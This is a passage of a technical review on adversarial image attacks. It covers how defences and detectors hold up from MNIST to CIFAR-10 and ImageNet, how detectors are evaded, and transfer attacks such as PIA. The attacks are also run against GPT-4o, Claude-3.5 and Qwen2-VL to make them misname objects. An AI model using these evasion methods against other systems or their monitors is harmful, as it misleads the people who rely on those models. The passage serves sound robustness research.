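| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23, 8% | 2.3, 80% | 22, 78% |
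| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 0.44, 77% | 1.3, 39% | 36, 82% |

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 raised the CNN's accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 0% to 64% without adversarial training. It did not protect every image, because the edges of pen strokes are grey and the attack can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across 0.5.

Rounding gave no protection in ℓ2, because an attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels. Raising one black pixel to 0.5 is a change of ℓ2 size 0.5, and rounding then turns that pixel white. Changing three pixels this way gives a perturbation of size √(3 × 0.25) = 0.87, just under the median of 0.9.

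Mądry's network has a similar weakness. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images, fewer pixels than the ordinary CNN required. Schott and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Even in ℓ∞, the network beats ABS with rounding at 0.3, the budget used to train it, but would lose clearly at 0.35.

Gradient attacks made the network look much more robust in ℓ2 than it was. DeepFool needed a median change of 9.0 and the basic iterative method 4.8, while the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, needed only 1.4. Mądry and colleagues had tested the network in ℓ2 with PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. The thresholds are a likely cause, because they hide gradients from the attack. For the same reason, the average ℓ2 distances given earlier for Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network may be too high.

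#### A model that compares digits

ABS stands for "analysis by synthesis". Schott and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, the model searches for the best match that each generator can produce, then chooses the digit whose generator produced the best one. The quality of these matches changes only gradually as the image changes, so Schott and colleagues could calculate a distance within which the chosen digit cannot change. This guaranteed ℓ2 distance averages 0.69. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best match.

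The attacks needed a median change of 2.3, but the smallest changes that would fool the model could be well below that. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may have an unfair advantage because it has no ordinary gradients to attack. They tried to compensate by estimating gradients numerically and by designing an attack that pulls an image towards the best match from another class.

Schott et al. would call MNIST solved only if a model had at least 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class. Many of the adversarial examples for their ABS model did look like this, while those for Mądry's network had clearly visible changes that made little sense. But ABS did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment, it had only 54% accuracy without any attack, less than the 65% of Isong's tiny network.

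Two later results, both described above, support Schott and colleagues' doubts about MNIST. Square Attack's success confirms that gradient attacks alone are not enough on this dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that perfect accuracy at ε = 0.3 is the wrong goal.

### Detectors that worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. They first ran their ℓ2 attack on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. The table includes the detectors they tested this way on both datasets, except those that worked on neither.

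| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to recognise attacks | catch 98% or more | catch 70%, but reject 40% of ordinary images |
| Principal components | works | finds no difference |
| Kernel density | works | fails |
| Dropout | catches 75% | catches 95% |

A detector with a 40% false-alarm rate is almost useless. If 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, this detector catches 70 of them but also rejects 3,960 ordinary images, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

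The principal-components detector's failure is the easiest to explain. Principal component analysis describes each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the images in a dataset vary along them, from most to least. On MNIST, adversarial images contained far more of the last patterns than ordinary digits did. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns lie mostly on the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits. The last 74 of the 784 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. Attacks make the border slightly grey, and the detector responded only to that change. It fails on CIFAR-10 because the photographs have no empty border, and an attack can evade it on MNIST by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

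The kernel-density detector compares the output of the network's last hidden layer with the outputs for training images of the predicted class. If the new output is far from the others, the detector rejects the image. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical of their class than the originals did. The detector was of some use on MNIST, where the average ℓ2 change an attack needed rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 when the attack was designed to evade it, which is large enough for people to begin to notice.

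A defence doesn't always look better on MNIST. The dropout detector, which randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the prediction changes, caught a larger share of attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that evaded it 98% of the time. The average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where it was still invisible to people.

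A detector first tested on ImageNet's large photographs caught 80% of attacks there without false alarms, but it did badly on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its first stage caught 62% of attacks on MNIST, with 37% false alarms, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms. However, the ImageNet test used an older attack, so the difference may be due more to the attack than to the size of the images.

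Carlini and Wagner recommend never testing a defence on MNIST alone. In 2017 they considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test, but thought better defences might have to be tested on harder datasets such as ImageNet.

### Whether larger images are easier to attack

#### The case against the network

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that networks become easier to fool as the number of input values, d, grows. In the earlier linear example, an ℓ∞ attack shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A neuron's d weights usually start training with a typical size of 1/√d, so that its output doesn't grow with d. The shift is then about d × ε/√d = ε√d.

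The square root of d, the number of input values, is about seven times as large for a 224×224 photograph as for a CIFAR-10 image. If nothing else changed, a network for such photographs would tolerate about a seventh of the ε that a CIFAR-10 network does. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d itself, because they did not account for weights shrinking as inputs are added.

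Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d rule for nearly all common network designs with random starting weights. In their experiments, the dependence on d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as regularisation increased. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve accuracy, but it made the networks much easier to fool. Two networks with similar accuracy may therefore differ in robustness because one trained for longer.

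#### The case against the data

Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), look for the cause of adversarial examples in the distribution of the images. According to the summary in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), they show that with enough dimensions, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples, provided that the images fill the cube of possible pixel values and no class is too concentrated in any part of it.

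A decision boundary in such a cube can be very close to a typical image. Suppose every pixel value is random and independent, and a classifier decides whether the average brightness is above 0.5. With many pixels, the average is nearly always very close to 0.5. The typical ℓ2 distance to the boundary is about 0.29 whatever the number of pixels, while the typical distance between two random images is 11 for 784 values and 158 for 150,528. The typical ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, which is the amount every value must change to reach it, is about 0.01 for the smaller image and less than 0.001 for the larger one.

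Real images do not meet these conditions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs do not fill the cube, and that they become more concentrated as resolution rises because neighbouring pixels grow more alike. MNIST violates the conditions more simply, since some border pixels are nearly always 0. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also describes a later proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if the classes are concentrated enough. This requires the volume of each class to shrink exponentially as dimensions are added.

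#### Enlarged digits

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* uses enlarged MNIST digits as a test case, which helps to separate the effect of an image's pixel count from that of its content. Repeating each pixel in a 2×2 block gives a 56×56 image of the same digit with 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image has.

Enlarging a digit need not make it easier to attack. A classifier can first average each 2×2 block of pixels and then use the original 28×28 network. If an attack changes every pixel by at most ε, each block average also changes by at most ε, so the classifier is at least as robust in ℓ∞ as the original network. Averaging at least halves the ℓ2 size of the change, so an ℓ2 attack must make a change at least twice as large as before.

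Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find this solution. In the resizing experiment described earlier, Pan and Zufelt's enlarged MNIST images were generally easier to attack than the 14×14 versions. The content of the images limits how robust a classifier *could* be, while the number of inputs affects how robust a trained network usually is, so the two sides of the dispute are answering different questions. CIFAR-10 can be harder to defend than an enlarged digit with the same number of values because its photographs are harder to tell apart.

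*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) approaches the question by keeping the photographs at 224×224 pixels and restricting attacks to a subspace of the input. In a random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, the gradient available to an ℓ2 attack is typically half as long, so the attack needs twice the budget under a simple linear estimate. This test avoids training a new network for each image size, but it doesn't show how a network trained on smaller images would behave.

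### Whether rankings of transfer attacks survive

Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran seven transfer attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All seven use momentum, take ten steps and have a budget of 16/255. They differ in how they alter the image copies used to compute gradients. PIA and PIA-Mix are the paper's own methods.

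The table averages success rates over all the models except the surrogate, Inception-v3. The published averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds.

| Attack | Main idea | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI | imitates shifted copies by smoothing the gradient | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| DI | resizes and pads the image | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| BSR | shuffles blocks of the image and rotates them slightly | 68.8% | 73.9% |
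| SIA | shuffles blocks and transforms each one separately | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| SID | resizes to several scales and blends parts of the image | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| PIA | tilts the image, as if seen from another angle | 75.9% | 79.7% |
| PIA-Mix | uses PIA for half of the copies and SID for the rest | 77.5% | 83.1% |

The percentages are not comparable across the two columns because the ImageNet targets are seven undefended networks, while the CIFAR-10 targets are one undefended network and two defended ones. On both datasets, PIA-Mix and PIA come first, followed by BSR, SIA and SID, with DI and TI far behind. The order within the lower two groups differs between the datasets.

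Part of this change comes from the choice of targets. TI beats DI on CIFAR-10 only because it does better on the two defended networks. Against MobileNet-v2, the undefended target, DI beats TI by 78.5% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and by 79.5% to 67.8% on ImageNet.

With MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, PIA-Mix still comes first on both datasets, but other differences almost disappear on CIFAR-10. SID beats SIA by nine points on ImageNet but by only half a point on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the perturbation budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. All seven attacks fool the undefended Inception-v3 target at least 97.9% of the time, which leaves little room to rank them. Repeating the test at 8/255 would give a better comparison.

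CIFAR-10 is a fairer test of PIA than ImageNet. Liang and colleagues chose PIA's settings by comparing success rates on the same eight ImageNet networks they used in the main results, which probably inflates its ImageNet results. They then used those settings unchanged on CIFAR-10, where PIA's lead over SID was slightly larger than on ImageNet, so the tuning is unlikely to explain all of its success.

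#### Beyond similar networks

CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about transfer to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them differently from a convolutional network. Liang and colleagues left transformers out of their CIFAR-10 test because they considered the images too small for them. On ImageNet, PIA-Mix images computed on a ResNet-50 fooled the other three convolutional networks at least 98.5% of the time, but fooled ConViT, a transformer-based network, only 58.5% of the time. Near-perfect transfer among convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 may therefore exaggerate the risk to a more varied set of models.

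Liang and colleagues also tried five of the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude-3.5 and Qwen2-VL, three large models that answer questions about images. They computed the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and asked each model to name the main object.

| Attack | ImageNet classifiers | Models that answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | 77.1% | 62.0% |
| SIA | 76.0% | 64.0% |
| SID | 82.2% | 66.0% |
| PIA | 82.9% | 69.0% |
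| PIA-Mix | 85.5% | 75.0% |

The order is almost the same, which suggests that rankings from ordinary classifiers are also useful for quite different models. The classifier averages include the surrogate, but every attack fooled it on all images, so the order is unaffected. The percentages are less informative. Each model was tested on only 100 photographs, so a rate of 75% on one model is uncertain by about eight percentage points. The results also don't include an error rate for unaltered photographs, so some of the successes may be objects that the models would have misnamed anyway. Claude-3.5 judged whether the answers, including its own, were right.

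### What small datasets are good for

Attacking small images takes much less computing time. On an RTX 3090 GPU, Liang and colleagues needed 0.74 seconds to attack one ImageNet photograph with PIA, and 8.1 seconds with L2T, a method that searches for the best combination of transformations. With one surrogate and one budget, attacking 10,000 photographs would take about two hours with PIA and almost 23 with L2T. A fair comparison needs several surrogates and budgets, as well as repeated runs, so it is often practical only on small datasets.

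The smallest adversarial change is also easier to calculate exactly for a small network. A network built from ReLUs, units that output zero until their input is positive, is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are on. Within one region, a computer can find the smallest ℓ∞ change exactly. But each unit that the attack can switch on or off may double the number of regions, so ten such units give up to 1,024 regions and forty give up to about a trillion. A complete search is sometimes possible for a small MNIST network.

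Knowing the exact size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification helps researchers judge attacks as well as defences. If that size is 0.12 for a digit and the smallest change PGD finds is 0.15, PGD's result is 25% too large. Without the exact value, researchers can only compare PGD with other attacks, which may have the same weakness.

Failures on small images are generally more informative than successes. Carlini and Wagner defeated both detectors based on trained networks on MNIST with changes only 10% to 13% larger than usual, so there was little reason to then try these detectors on larger photographs. Success on MNIST may depend on the images' black borders or two shades of grey. It therefore makes sense to start with MNIST to find coding errors and obvious weaknesses, use CIFAR-10 for the full comparison, and then repeat the main result on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs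 with more than one kind of network.

### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main findings by what the experiments show about larger photographs.

| Finding on small images | Larger photographs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated attacks defeat undefended networks | carries over | Pan and Zufelt's ImageNet networks kept at most 3.1% accuracy |
| Resizing, block and perspective attacks fall into the same broad order | carries over from CIFAR-10 | Liang and colleagues found it on ImageNet too |
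| Defended surrogates work better against defended targets | carries over | Awad and colleagues found the same on ImageNet |
| Thresholds block most changes | does not carry over | photographs need many shades |
| Border pixels reveal an attack | does not carry over | the detector already fails on CIFAR-10 |
| PGD transfers better than FGSM between undefended networks | not reliable | the basic iterative method did worse than FGSM on ImageNet |
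| Attacks transfer almost perfectly between undefended networks | only for similar networks | far fewer succeed against transformers |
| Thresholds partly protect Fashion-MNIST | untested | the argument rests on its black background |
| PIA's best settings are the same at every image size | untested | Liang and colleagues tuned them only on ImageNet |
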